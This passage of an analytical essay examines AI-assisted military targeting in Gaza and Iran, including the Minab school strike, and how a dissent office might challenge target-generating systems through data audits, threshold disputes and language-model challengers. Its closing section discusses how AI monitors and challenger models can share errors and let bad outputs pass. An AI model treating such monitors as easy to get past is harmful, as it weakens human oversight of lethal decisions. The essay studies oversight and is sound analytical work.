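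Lawyers face a similar difficulty. They cannot determine proportionality, which concerns whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, from a percentage of confidence in a man's identity. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, traces the habit of reducing targeting to quantities back to the Vietnam War. It argues that over-reliance on computed outputs can displace the contextual judgment that proportionality requires. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly warns of states treating probabilities as substitutes for legal assessment. Neither publication shows how often lawyers have deferred to a computed output.

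An estimate differs most from a nomination when software rates people. If software marks a rocket launcher in a satellite image, a reviewer can look at the image and may see a water tank, but a reviewer can't see membership of an armed group this way. An analyst may still add intercepts or other evidence before a person's entry reaches the target bank, which gives the challenger more to examine. Engineers may also be able to explain the software's output, since they sit in the Israeli target room too, according to *JUSTICE* (2026), a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers.

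Language models offer another way to supply the missing argument. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites several people familiar with American operations in Iran who said that tools such as Anthropic's Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets. Such a model could attach a paragraph of reasons to every nomination. A challenger could then dispute those reasons, but they might not be what raised the score, and refuting them might leave the real cause unchallenged.

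### Review under pressure

The Israeli officers' testimony, which the army disputes, gives some idea of what a reviewer can check in 20 seconds. According to Meyer, the officers said they mostly confirmed that the target was a man. That check catches cases where the system has picked out a woman's phone. It cannot distinguish a fighter from his brother or his taxi driver, since all three would pass, so it does almost nothing to test whether the software was right about membership.

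The American account, by contrast, suggests that a reviewer can stop reviewing even when nobody has told him to hurry. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little view of why the software had flagged them. This is one soldier's experience at second hand, and it includes no count of the targets he accepted or how many were wrong.

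It is understandable for a reviewer to accept every nomination. If nine in ten are correct, accepting them all lets the reviewer finish early and be wrong only one time in ten. The incorrect nomination looks much like the others on the screen, and the reviewer may never hear what happened to it. After a few hundred acceptances without bad news, a sceptic would have reason to relax, though there may be no bad news only because nobody checked.

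Faster software may also have removed some accidental checks. Lyngaas reports on a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised Maven for replacing a process in which people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The manual process was tedious and must have introduced mistakes of its own, but it required much more attention than a single click, because a person had to handle each detection several times before anyone could act on it.

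A human rights commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval might not be enough to ensure human control. Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, warned that a person can become an "approval button" without the time, information or ability to challenge a system's recommendations. Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, raised the problem of recommendations that nobody can reconstruct.

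Mysyshyn's three conditions are useful because an army can meet one without the others. Adding reviewers would allow more time for each nomination, but they would still lack information if the nomination were only a score. A well-informed junior officer might still be unable to delay a strike.

The hearing was weaker evidence that targeting already outruns verification. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, two of them from Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. The documents submitted for the record include the +972 investigation of Lavender. Speakers at such hearings who cite short review times in Gaza are often relying on the same six officers, so the repetition does not add independent confirmation.

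Four months earlier, a Pentagon official had made a narrower admission. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* recounts a Senate hearing on 19 May, at which Senator Joni Ernst said that the department was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace its directive on autonomous weapons had not foreseen. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and the lessons of the war with Iran. He also spoke approvingly of new autonomous systems. He was conceding that the rules lag behind the technology, not that reviewers cannot keep up.

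### When every strike passes

Sebastian Ben Daniel, an Israeli academic and journalist, argued in 2026 that scale would still be a problem even if people reviewed every nomination properly. Rules that apply to one target at a time lose their force when the number of targets is unlimited, because each strike can satisfy them while nobody judges the total.

The reported Israeli limits on civilian deaths show how this could happen. Meyer writes that, according to the officers, the army decided early in the war to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. The army says it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. If the limit were 15 and commanders approved 1,000 such strikes, up to 15,000 civilians could die without any strike exceeding the limit. A reviewer who opened any one file would find that the strike complied, and would have no ground for objecting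 to the other 999.

The army's attacks used to be limited by how few targets it could identify, even though no rule set that limit. Kochavi's claim that analysts once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza implies that the army could not have attacked thousands of newly identified targets in a few weeks, whatever its lawyers allowed. Meyer adds that the army had historically reserved assassination for people it had thoroughly assessed and found to be senior operatives. A lawyer could approve every case on a short list of senior operatives without the total becoming very large. If software can extend the list to tens of thousands, the same case-by-case approval could allow a very large total.

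Software may not be the only cause of the total. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, attributes the increase in bombing to Israel's massive retaliation and says the destruction might have been the same without AI. An army that wants to bomb heavily can hit old targets again or choose new ones with less care. A weaker version of Ben Daniel's point still holds, because a large target bank makes it easier for an army to bomb on that scale while approving each strike under its usual rules.

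International law requires a state that uses force in self-defence to keep the campaign as a whole proportionate, in addition to judging each attack. But governments and courts argue over whether a campaign meets that standard, often after the fighting, and the legal adviser reviewing a target file does not decide it.

Ben Daniel's argument is a stronger objection to case-level challenge than the arithmetic is. An office with unlimited staff could examine all 1,000 nominations, find no fault in any of them and leave the total number of civilian deaths unchanged. But the total is also the kind of subject dissent offices know how to handle. Whether killing thousands of junior fighters will weaken an armed group faster than it can recruit is a large judgment, and a single devil's advocate paper could set out its assumptions and defend a rival thesis. The review department would first need standing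 on military operations, which it has long lacked.

Some critics conclude that the number of nominated targets has to come down. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36, want governments to stop relying on AI to recommend targets until international rules are in place. A milder proposal would limit nominations to the number that people can properly examine. If each target takes four hours to review, ten reviewers working eight-hour days could examine 20 a day.

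Few commanders would accept such a cap in a major war. Lyngaas explains that military thinkers describe combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts, and the side that completes the cycle faster has the advantage. Armies buy targeting software largely for that speed. A cap set by reviewers would remove much of it, and an enemy would not have to adopt the same limit. The cap would be easier to defend for non-urgent targets, such as a junior fighter's family home, than for a launcher preparing to fire.

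### Intelligence services never read everything

Intelligence services gave up reading every item long ago, so the unread material cited in the argument from scale is not a new emergency. Trager's chapter cites a 2010 measurement at one body that collects raw information. Staff there had processed under 1 per cent of the items in its databases and passed under 1 per cent of the processed items on to research analysts. The analysts said that only a few per cent of what regularly reached them added anything significant to the questions they were working on.

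Out of a million stored items, staff processed fewer than 10,000 and passed on fewer than 100, of which perhaps a handful proved useful. The passage Trager quotes gives the final share as 0.000001 per cent. This looks like an error, because three successive steps of 1 per cent leave one part in a million, which is 0.0001 per cent. The measurement comes from one organisation in one year, and Trager takes it from a later article. But the general lesson hardly depends on the exact figure. Services that saw almost none of what they collected still produced estimates, and dissent offices still found weaknesses in them.

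On this view, checking is still worthwhile at 2 per cent coverage. Nobody dismissed the review department for not reading every intercept, and its best work came from a few well-chosen questions. Kashi's search for Hezbollah's anti-ship missile began with such a question.

The comparison fails in one important way, because an unread intercept causes nothing by itself. The service may miss a warning, as the Israeli navy did with the missile, but the next step still depends on somebody noticing something. A nomination already proposes an attack, and if the dissent office doesn't reach it, the nomination continues through the ordinary review and may end in a strike. Selective reading is therefore much safer for intercepts than for nominations.

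An army could reverse that default and hold every nomination until the office cleared it, but then the queue would grow by 980 a day. Trager, however, concludes from the 2010 figures that analysts no longer need to go through items one by one, because they can extract information from the accumulated mass. A dissent office could likewise look for patterns across the thousands of nominations in a target bank. It might then find a fault that affected hundreds of people, but a man wrongly listed for a reason unique to his case would still depend on whoever had opened his file.

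## The case for challenging the system that generates the targets

A dissent office that cannot read 1,000 nominations a day can still examine the rules that produce them. On this view, it should challenge the data, definitions and thresholds behind the whole list and leave individual entries to analysts and lawyers. Clarata Trager (Clareta Treger in her own spelling), a reserve major in Israeli intelligence, makes a version of this argument in her chapter of the 2023 book on the review department.

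Trager writes about machine-based intelligence in general and does not discuss target banks. Applying her argument to them therefore extends it, although one of her examples, a model that predicts who will carry out an attack, is similar to a target bank.

### Review nearer the production floor

The review department has traditionally waited until an estimate is almost finished. At least a few collectors and analysts have read the raw reports behind such an estimate, and a reviewer can ask them about it. But nobody reads very large data sets item by item. Trager worries that people who do not know the data will mistake a correlation for a cause, or assume that whatever is missing from the data does not exist. A reader of the finished product would not see either mistake. She concludes that reviewers of machine-based products have to start much closer to what she calls the production floor,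 where people choose the data and design the inquiry.

An American strike in Iran illustrates what late review can miss. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the air campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The newspaper relied on anonymous officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

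The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. A second reviewer reading the same file would probably have approved it too, but someone who examined how the information got into the file would have had a better chance of finding the mistake.

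Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI, while the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times list heavy reliance on AI tools among several causes. The case for challenging the generating system holds whichever account is right, because that system includes the records and working rules as well as the model. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the related argument that asking only whether an AI mistook the school for a military building overlooks how AI can amplify existing failures.

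### Faults in the data

The first fault Trager lists is data that do not represent the cases an analyst is asking about. Her example is the digital divide. If only some people use a technology, data from it cover only those people, even when the question concerns everyone. She thinks intelligence services may make this worse by favouring their best secret sources, which give a skewed sample from the start.

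Software that learns from known suspects has its own form of this problem. In February 2023 the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024), in a question-and-answer document on Israel's digital tools in Gaza, concludes that this was either Lavender or a tool using the same technology, and calls the method positive unlabelled learning. Developers give the algorithm data on people the army already suspects and on many others whom nobody has classified. The algorithm looks for characteristics that the suspects share, then searches for them in everyone else.

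The fighters an army has already found may differ from those it has not. Suppose that 10 per cent of men are fighters, both among heavy phone users and among light users, and that the army has identified 60 per cent of the fighters who are heavy users but only 20 per cent of those who are light users. Then 6 per cent of heavy users are labelled as suspects, compared with 2 per cent of light users. A model that learned from these labels without correcting for the difference in detection would rate heavy users as three times as likely to be fighters, although in this example phone use is unrelated to membership.

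The method also leaves the army's training data without a group of confirmed civilians, so developers cannot directly count how many civilians the model flags. They have to make assumptions or check a separate sample by other means. Human Rights Watch says the process relies largely on unsubstantiated guesswork. That is a fair description of a list nobody has checked independently, but a good sample would reduce the guesswork.

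The next fault comes from filtering. Trager stresses that people actively choose which database to use and which dates to include. In the Minab case, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database from which the US military develops targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. Somebody had chosen which database would count as authoritative, even if nobody chose to exclude the analyst's note.

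Data can also be wrong, incomplete or out of date. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the Israeli army's public evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the figures, but they resembled data for projecting civilian harm. If planners relied on such figures, they would have underestimated the expected harm in every block whose population had grown, and each lawyer would have received a different file with the same kind of error.

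Old data can also affect identities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), relaying the +972 investigation, lists among Lavender's reported errors a man with the same name as a Hamas member and someone who had inherited a phone number. Trager adds that deliberate deception may cause faults in the data. An armed group that knew how an army tracked phones could give its old handsets to civilians.

Her list also includes a mistake that data scientists call leakage, in which the training data already contain the answer. If developers train a model to predict attacks using the records of people detained for terrorism, the model may learn that arrest predicts an attack, although the arrest often came afterwards. A targeting model could similarly learn that a thick file indicates a fighter, because intelligence officers collect more about a man once they suspect him. The model would then perform very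 well on known fighters and much less well on men nobody had investigated.

Finally, she argues that the way a service stores and cleans its data reflects one interpretation of the world and steers analysts towards certain kinds of analysis. At Minab, the American target coding still labelled the school building as part of the military installation, according to Just Security, a law and policy publication. If a database records a compound as one object, an analyst has no obvious place to note that one corner of it has become a school.

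### Faults in the design and changes in the world

The other half of Trager's list covers the algorithm's design and what happens to it in use, starting with questions that analysts have translated badly into measurable signatures. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, which describes a "target machine" that could raise a person's suspicion rating for sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, or for repeatedly changing phones or addresses. The army wants to know whether a man is a fighter, but these signs partly measure whether he knows one or moves house often. A residents' chat group for a block of flats could connect 40 families to one militant neighbour.

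Accounts differ on whether people or an algorithm chose the attributes Lavender looks for. Elliott describes a model in which people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds people who fit. Human Rights Watch describes an algorithm that works out the attributes from people already under suspicion. A challenger should dispute the attributes directly if Elliott is right, but if Human Rights Watch is right, it would be more useful to challenge the list of suspects, especially how the army decided who belonged on it. Human Rights Watch notes that Israeli military law uses very broad definitions, under which the army has banned Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank as terrorist organisations. It warns that such definitions would distort a targeting model if developers used them in training, though it does not claim to know that they did.

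A sudden change of context can make a good sign useless within days. Trager's example is the move from routine to emergency. On 13 October 2023, the army ordered more than one million people in northern Gaza to leave within 24 hours. Suppose that before the war 2 per cent of civilians and 20 per cent of fighters changed address in a given month. A change of address would then have been ten times as common among fighters, and a model could reasonably have given it a lot of weight. If 60 per cent of both groups moved after the order, a change of address would no longer help distinguish fighters from civilians. But a model that kept the old weight would raise the ratings of 60 per cent of civilians instead of 2 per cent. The war also cut electricity and damaged the phone network, which made location data less reliable.

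Gradual change is harder to notice because there is no obvious day to recheck everything. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the Minab school lay inside the military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The record of the site as a military facility may have been correct when somebody entered it, but it gradually became less accurate as the wall went up, the school gained a separate entrance, and it operated openly year after year.

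The last fault on the list is feedback that confirms earlier output. Trager expects future algorithms to learn from their own results, which could make them repeat and enlarge an error while making it harder to find. In targeting, this could happen if a system wrongly nominated a taxi driver, the army killed him and a clerk recorded him as a militant. The next version of the model would then have one more example of a militant who drove a taxi. There is no public evidence that Israel has trained a model on its own strikes in this way. But RUSI says there has been no indication of any process to correct the model while the army was using it. Without correction, an error would persist even if the model learned nothing new.

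Besides technical mistakes, Trager warns that people who already hold a dominant view may design the data processing to support it. They may choose training sets and experiments that "prove" a hypothesis or a capability, even without bad intent. Aman's analysts did something similar without computers in 1973, when they fitted the warnings of war into their existing theory. A reviewer brought in only after the results were ready would find them consistent with what the organisation already believed.

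### Reviewers inside the producing units

Trager proposes that the department spend less time on its classic papers about the enemy and more on Aman itself and the early stages of intelligence work. Its staff would come from several disciplines and know much more about technology. It would also have help from what she calls a review network, which would review work and control quality inside the units that produce intelligence.

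She describes the network in only a few lines. It would include trustees, people in the units whom the department could rely on, and shared working practices with criteria and a map of the main risks. It would also need its own tools and training. She proposes that Aman build it, but does not say how many trustees there would be, what they could demand to see or whom they would report to.

A trustee in a targeting unit would be useful mainly for noticing decisions as people made them. If an officer lowered the threshold one evening because a commander had asked for more targets, the trustee could report the change the next morning. An office outside the unit might learn of it only from a sudden rise in nominations, or not at all.

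The drawback of this arrangement is that a trustee, unlike the department's own staff, would work for the people under review. A trustee whose career depends on the head of the targeting unit has good reason to stay quiet. One solution would be to limit the trustee's duty to reporting facts, such as a new data source, a lower threshold or a wider definition, because keeping an accurate log of changes takes much less courage than writing a paper against one's own commander. The central office would then decide whether to argue against the change.

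### Decisions that a challenger can dispute

A system that generates targets may hold billions of data points and use a model that nobody can fully explain, but people still decide who counts as a target, which score puts someone on the list, and how old a record may be before somebody has to check it again. Each of these few decisions could be written down in one sentence. A dissent office can treat each one as it would an intelligence estimate, by setting out the assumptions behind it and arguing for a different decision.

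The threshold is the best example because its effects are easy to calculate. Suppose the system scores a population of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 of whom are fighters. With a strict threshold, the system detects 80 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. A looser threshold raises those rates to 90 and 3 per cent.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
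| Fighters on the list | 24,000 | 27,000 |
| Others on the list | 9,700 | 29,100 |
| Total names | 33,700 | 56,100 |
| Share of names that are wrong | 29% | 52% |

The looser threshold adds 3,000 fighters and 19,400 people who are not fighters, or more than six wrong names for every fighter gained. The numbers are invented and do not describe Lavender, but they show why small percentages matter when fighters are rare. In this population, raising the detection rate by one percentage point adds 300 fighters, while raising the false positive rate by one point adds 9,700 people who are not fighters.

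Analysts would remove some of the wrong names later. If they caught half of them under either threshold, 4,850 would remain on the strict list and 14,550 on the loose one, so loosening the threshold would still add 9,700 wrong names after review. A dissent office could dispute the threshold in one paper, whereas trying to find those names by spending four hours on each of the 56,100 files would take it about 112 working years.

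A commander could reply that 3,000 more fighters are worth the additional errors, or that analysts will catch nearly all of the errors. Both are serious arguments that the calculation does not refute. But they depend on assumptions about the value of killing a junior fighter and the quality of later checks, and a dissent office is used to questioning such assumptions. Without a challenge, the commander might never have to state them, because a change from one score to another can look like a technical adjustment.

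The definition of a target may be even more open to dispute. The Gospel's reported categories include "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacks to create a shock. Human Rights Watch cites media reports in which current and former intelligence analysts say the aim is to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. That aim rests on a prediction about how a population will behave under bombing, which is much like the judgments the review department has argued over for 50 years. A devil's advocate could argue that the bombing would instead turn civilians against Israel, or leave them unable to pressure anybody. The office could write that paper without understanding the software. Even if the prediction were correct, attacking civilian structures for this purpose would raise separate legal questions.

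Rules about the age of data also rest on assumptions. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report on how American staff prepared the opening targets of the Iran war. They updated the records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and left many fixed sites largely unverified. Much of the intelligence was more than ten years old. This order made sense if the main danger was that a launcher had moved, but much less sense if a building's use could change. A short paper could have raised that possibility before the war. The targeting platform already had alerts for old information that needed to be verified again, but commanders reportedly set them aside to move quickly.

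### What a written challenge would contain

A challenge to the system could follow the form of the department's existing papers and begin with a short statement of the position it opposes. The following outline illustrates that form using the imaginary threshold above, since no intelligence service has published such a paper about a targeting system.

| Part | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| The decision | Who lowered the threshold, when and for what stated reason |
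| Its assumptions | Most added names are fighters, and analysts will remove the rest |
| Its reach | 22,400 nominations that exist only because of the change |
| The rival thesis | Most added names are not fighters, and analysts miss many of them |
| The evidence | An independent check of a random sample of the added names |
| A deciding test | The share of wrong names at which either side would give way |
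| The request | Restore the old threshold and recheck the added names |

Deciding whom to address in the paper's first line may take some work. Trager asks who is responsible for an algorithm's output and biases, and mentions the data scientist, the collection officer and the senior analyst who interprets the result. If nobody has taken responsibility for a threshold, the office has nobody to address the paper to and should report that as a problem.

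This kind of paper differs from a complaint about one file because it disputes a decision that affects many nominations. If the office disputes a new threshold, it should list the nominations that the old one would have excluded. If it disputes a data source, it should list those that would fall below the threshold without that source. Some decisions will affect a few dozen names and others tens of thousands, so a small office can reasonably use these counts to choose its subjects.

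Gathering the evidence takes less work than the length of the list suggests. Suppose the army believes 10 per cent of the 56,100 names on its list are wrong. The office draws 100 names at random, checks them against other sources and finds that 52 are wrong. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the army's figure is far too low. The margin would be nearly the same if the list held ten times as many names. If each check takes four hours, one person could finish all 100 in ten weeks, and four people could do so in less than three.

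Checking the sample is harder than choosing it, because the office needs a way to find out who is really a fighter without relying on the data that produced the score. If a man's rating came from his phone contacts, a reviewer who looks at those contacts again tests only whether the computer copied them correctly. For some people there may be no other source. The office should count them as unknown, and a large number of unknowns would be an argument against a loose threshold.

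The department's other methods would also work. In shadow analysis, the office would choose its own threshold from the same evidence and compare the resulting target list with the system's. In alternative thinking, it might ask which group of civilians would look most like fighters if half the population had just moved house. Peer review would suit a definition that is mostly sound but vague, such as one that doesn't specify whether a man who left an armed group five years ago still counts as a member.

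### Proposals and recent changes

People who want organised dissent in targeting often ask for a red team, a group whose job is to attack its own side's plan or system. According to Michael's INSS review, the Israeli book prefers "red team" to "devil's advocate" as a term for the department's own work. In the software industry, red-teaming usually means trying to make a system fail, for instance by feeding it misleading input. A targeting red team could do that, but it could also dispute the system's purpose and rules.

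Hudson, an American critic of the Iran campaign, objects that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such an audit could examine the whole system that generates targets, and the pause would give it more force than a dissent memo. But the audit would begin only after the harm, while a dissent office could dispute one of the system's thresholds in peacetime.

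US Central Command has made more limited changes since Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to the Maven Smart System. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building has a civilian use. The command also uses more public information and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes apply to the system rather than to single files, and the stronger refresh procedures directly address the weakness at Minab. However, Maven cannot correct old information in the military's authoritative databases.

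That account doesn't mention a dissent office or a red team. A force could keep one secret, so the omission is weak evidence that none exists. But no armed force is publicly known to have a standing office whose job is to argue against its targeting system, and Trager's network was still a recommendation when the book appeared in 2023.

The United States had meanwhile cut back the staff who came closest to doing such work. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022, called for closer analysis of risks and real-time mapping of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Aydogan reports that Central Command's unit had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the remaining civilian-harm staff reviewed the Minab site before the attack, according to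 Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. These teams mapped civilians and suggested less risky ways to attack, which gave them a reason to ask what a military record had left out, although they were not dissent offices.

Allies that receive American or other foreign software face an additional difficulty. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, describes commanders who must take responsibility for target recommendations from systems they did not build or review and cannot fully audit. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but does not yet define an operational standard. An Australian dissent office could therefore dispute how its own force used the recommendations, even if it could not dispute how a foreign developer trained the model.

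### Why software testing is not enough

An engineer might object that all this is just ordinary software testing. Competent developers already check for leakage, unrepresentative samples and models that get worse as the world changes. An army with good testers would find many of the faults on Trager's list without an officer from the review department, and would probably find them sooner.

The objection is right about those faults. But testing checks a system against its specification, the document that sets out what the system should do, while dissent can dispute the specification itself. Suppose the specification for the imaginary system requires it to detect at least 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flag no more than 3 per cent of everyone else. The system with the loose threshold passes, even though it puts 29,100 wrong names on the list. The tester has done the job properly, and only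 someone allowed to dispute the 3 per cent limit can call the result a failure.

Engineers also use a broader form of testing, called validation, to check whether a product meets the user's real needs. This is closer to dissent, and a bold validation team might well question the 3 per cent. But the user here is the army, which wants more targets, and the team would normally judge the system by how well it met that need. A dissent office could argue that the army was wrong to want more targets, because killing more junior fighters would not end the war or because the additional civilian deaths would bring in more recruits.

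Minab illustrates the difference. Some personnel at Central Command expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials whose account Zee News relays. Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and said nothing indicated that its software had failed. Both accounts could be true, since the software may have worked as the contract required while its users relied on a check that the contract did not include. A tester comparing the software with the contract would then have had no reason to report a defect, but a challenger could have asked Central Command who was responsible for noticing that a record was ten years old.

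## The case for using machines as challengers

If software can fill a target bank faster than people can read it, other software might do the reading. Trager presents this as an opportunity for intelligence review in general, not as a tested method. She writes that data tools let the review department "flatten the playing field" with the much larger research apparatus, without a substantial increase in resources. Reviewers usually concentrate on the few prized reports behind an estimate. With these tools, they could search all the data for anomalies and blind spots, then build rival theses from what they found.

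A machine challenger is software that people use to argue against another system's output or to search that output for faults. For a target bank, it could be a search program that looks for suspicious patterns across all the entries, or a language model that writes an argument against each one.

### Searching the whole target bank

A search program starts with the data in each entry, such as the coordinates, the type of target, the source and the date somebody last verified the record. It compares the location with public maps, registers of schools and clinics, and newer satellite images. If an entry fails a test, the program flags it and gives the reason. It then groups the flags by what the entries have in common, so that a reviewer sees one old survey with 60 doubtful records instead of 60 separate warnings.

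Suppose a bank holds 12,000 fixed sites, of which 3,000 have gone unverified for five years and 500 stand within 200 metres of a school. If the two conditions were unrelated, about 125 sites would meet both, and one reviewer spending an hour on each could check them in about three weeks. If the program found 300 such sites, the excess would need explaining. Perhaps the staff who update records had neglected old bases that towns had since absorbed, which would be a good subject for a paper.

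Some targeting experts want something similar after the Minab strike. The Decoder reports their suggestion that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the main database. A program with access to the right data could have repeated the comparison every month. If it had searched only the target database, it would have missed the analyst's 2019 note, as the planners did.

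The program also depends on how someone defines a fault. If most records in a bank are ten years old, a search for unusual entries will not flag them for their age. People are harder to check than buildings, because no public map shows who is a civilian. The program could still flag a phone number whose contacts had all changed within a month, which might mean that the phone had a new owner.

Trager would also use such tools on the intelligence organisation itself, drawing on the logs of its internal systems. In a targeting unit, the logs could show how many seconds each reviewer spent on a nomination and how many nominations he accepted in a row. Her example is an experiment in which the Dutch military's dissent office counted different units' forecasts and compared them with events. More than 80 per cent were accurate, and accuracy depended more on the complexity of the question than on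 the team's resources. A dissent office with equivalent figures for nominations would know which unit's work to read first.

### A written objection to every nomination

In the other design, a program gives a language model the whole file on a nomination and instructs it to argue that the nomination is wrong. The model proposes an innocent explanation for each sign, cites the records that support it and names a check that could settle the matter. A second program confirms that the cited records exist. A person then reads the objection alongside the file.

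A hurried analyst may see only a high score for the taxi driver whose phone was often near fighters' phones. A model that has processed every location record could show that the meetings took place at 40 addresses, lasted a few minutes each and never happened at night, and it could suggest looking for a taxi licence. These details are much more useful than a bare denial that he is a fighter, because they fit taxi driving better than fighting.

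But a model told to object will also object to correct nominations, as a human devil's advocate would. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that fluent machine text encourages readers to defer to it and that models invent facts. Invented evidence against a nomination is less dangerous than invented evidence for one, but a reviewer who has read a few invented objections might stop believing the genuine ones. Checking that a record exists would not reveal that the model had misread it.

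### Experiments with language models as devil's advocates

Some evidence suggests that a language model can help people argue better. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group had to pool its information to find the best one. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model followed the chat without seeing these facts itself. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

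All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a model (33 per cent) and in 52 of the 92 groups with one (57 per cent). The assisted groups were also more likely to vote unanimously, so the objections did not prevent agreement. However, nearly all participants with a model received summaries as well, so the experiment cannot show how much the devil's advocacy contributed.

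The task resembles Minab in that somebody had the decisive fact but the people who chose the target did not. It is less like deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group, because the army may have no decisive fact about him. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their method would help in such cases.

A model might also voice doubts that a junior person is afraid to raise, like those of the major who disguised his warning about the Syrian reactor as a brainstorming paper. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", on tasks such as choosing whom to promote. After every eight turns of conversation the model challenged the majority view, usually with a question. This made the atmosphere more flexible and people more satisfied.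 In another version, the junior could also send the model a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors then participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study measured how people experienced the discussion, not whether they decided correctly.

One junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, a 2025 study of a similar devil's advocate, said that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the extra argument also takes effort. Another participant thought that if the outcome would be the same either way, the group might as well decide without the AI and save the energy. These groups were discussing single decisions, whereas a targeting unit would face a new objection every few minutes.

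No armed force or intelligence service has publicly described using a language model to argue against individual nominations. The nearest known military use is a form of the search program. Zee News reports that, after Minab, Palantir developed tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that could disqualify it. Nobody has published how many targets these tools have flagged, or how often the flags were right.

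Militaries also use AI models for planning and training. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, the Pentagon's use of AI has expanded to red-teaming and wargaming on strategic questions. An earlier article in War on the Rocks describes an exercise with the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting in which a language model helped planners ask questions. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) want AI to play realistic adversaries for young officers. These uses are closer to the dissent office's traditional work on large judgments than to checking a target bank.

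### Models that make the same mistakes

A challenger helps only if it is right in cases where the generating system is wrong. Researchers measure this with the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both models fail on exactly the same cases.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, and found that graders passed wrong answers that they would have given too. A machine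 challenger could likewise let a bad nomination through because it would have made the same mistake.

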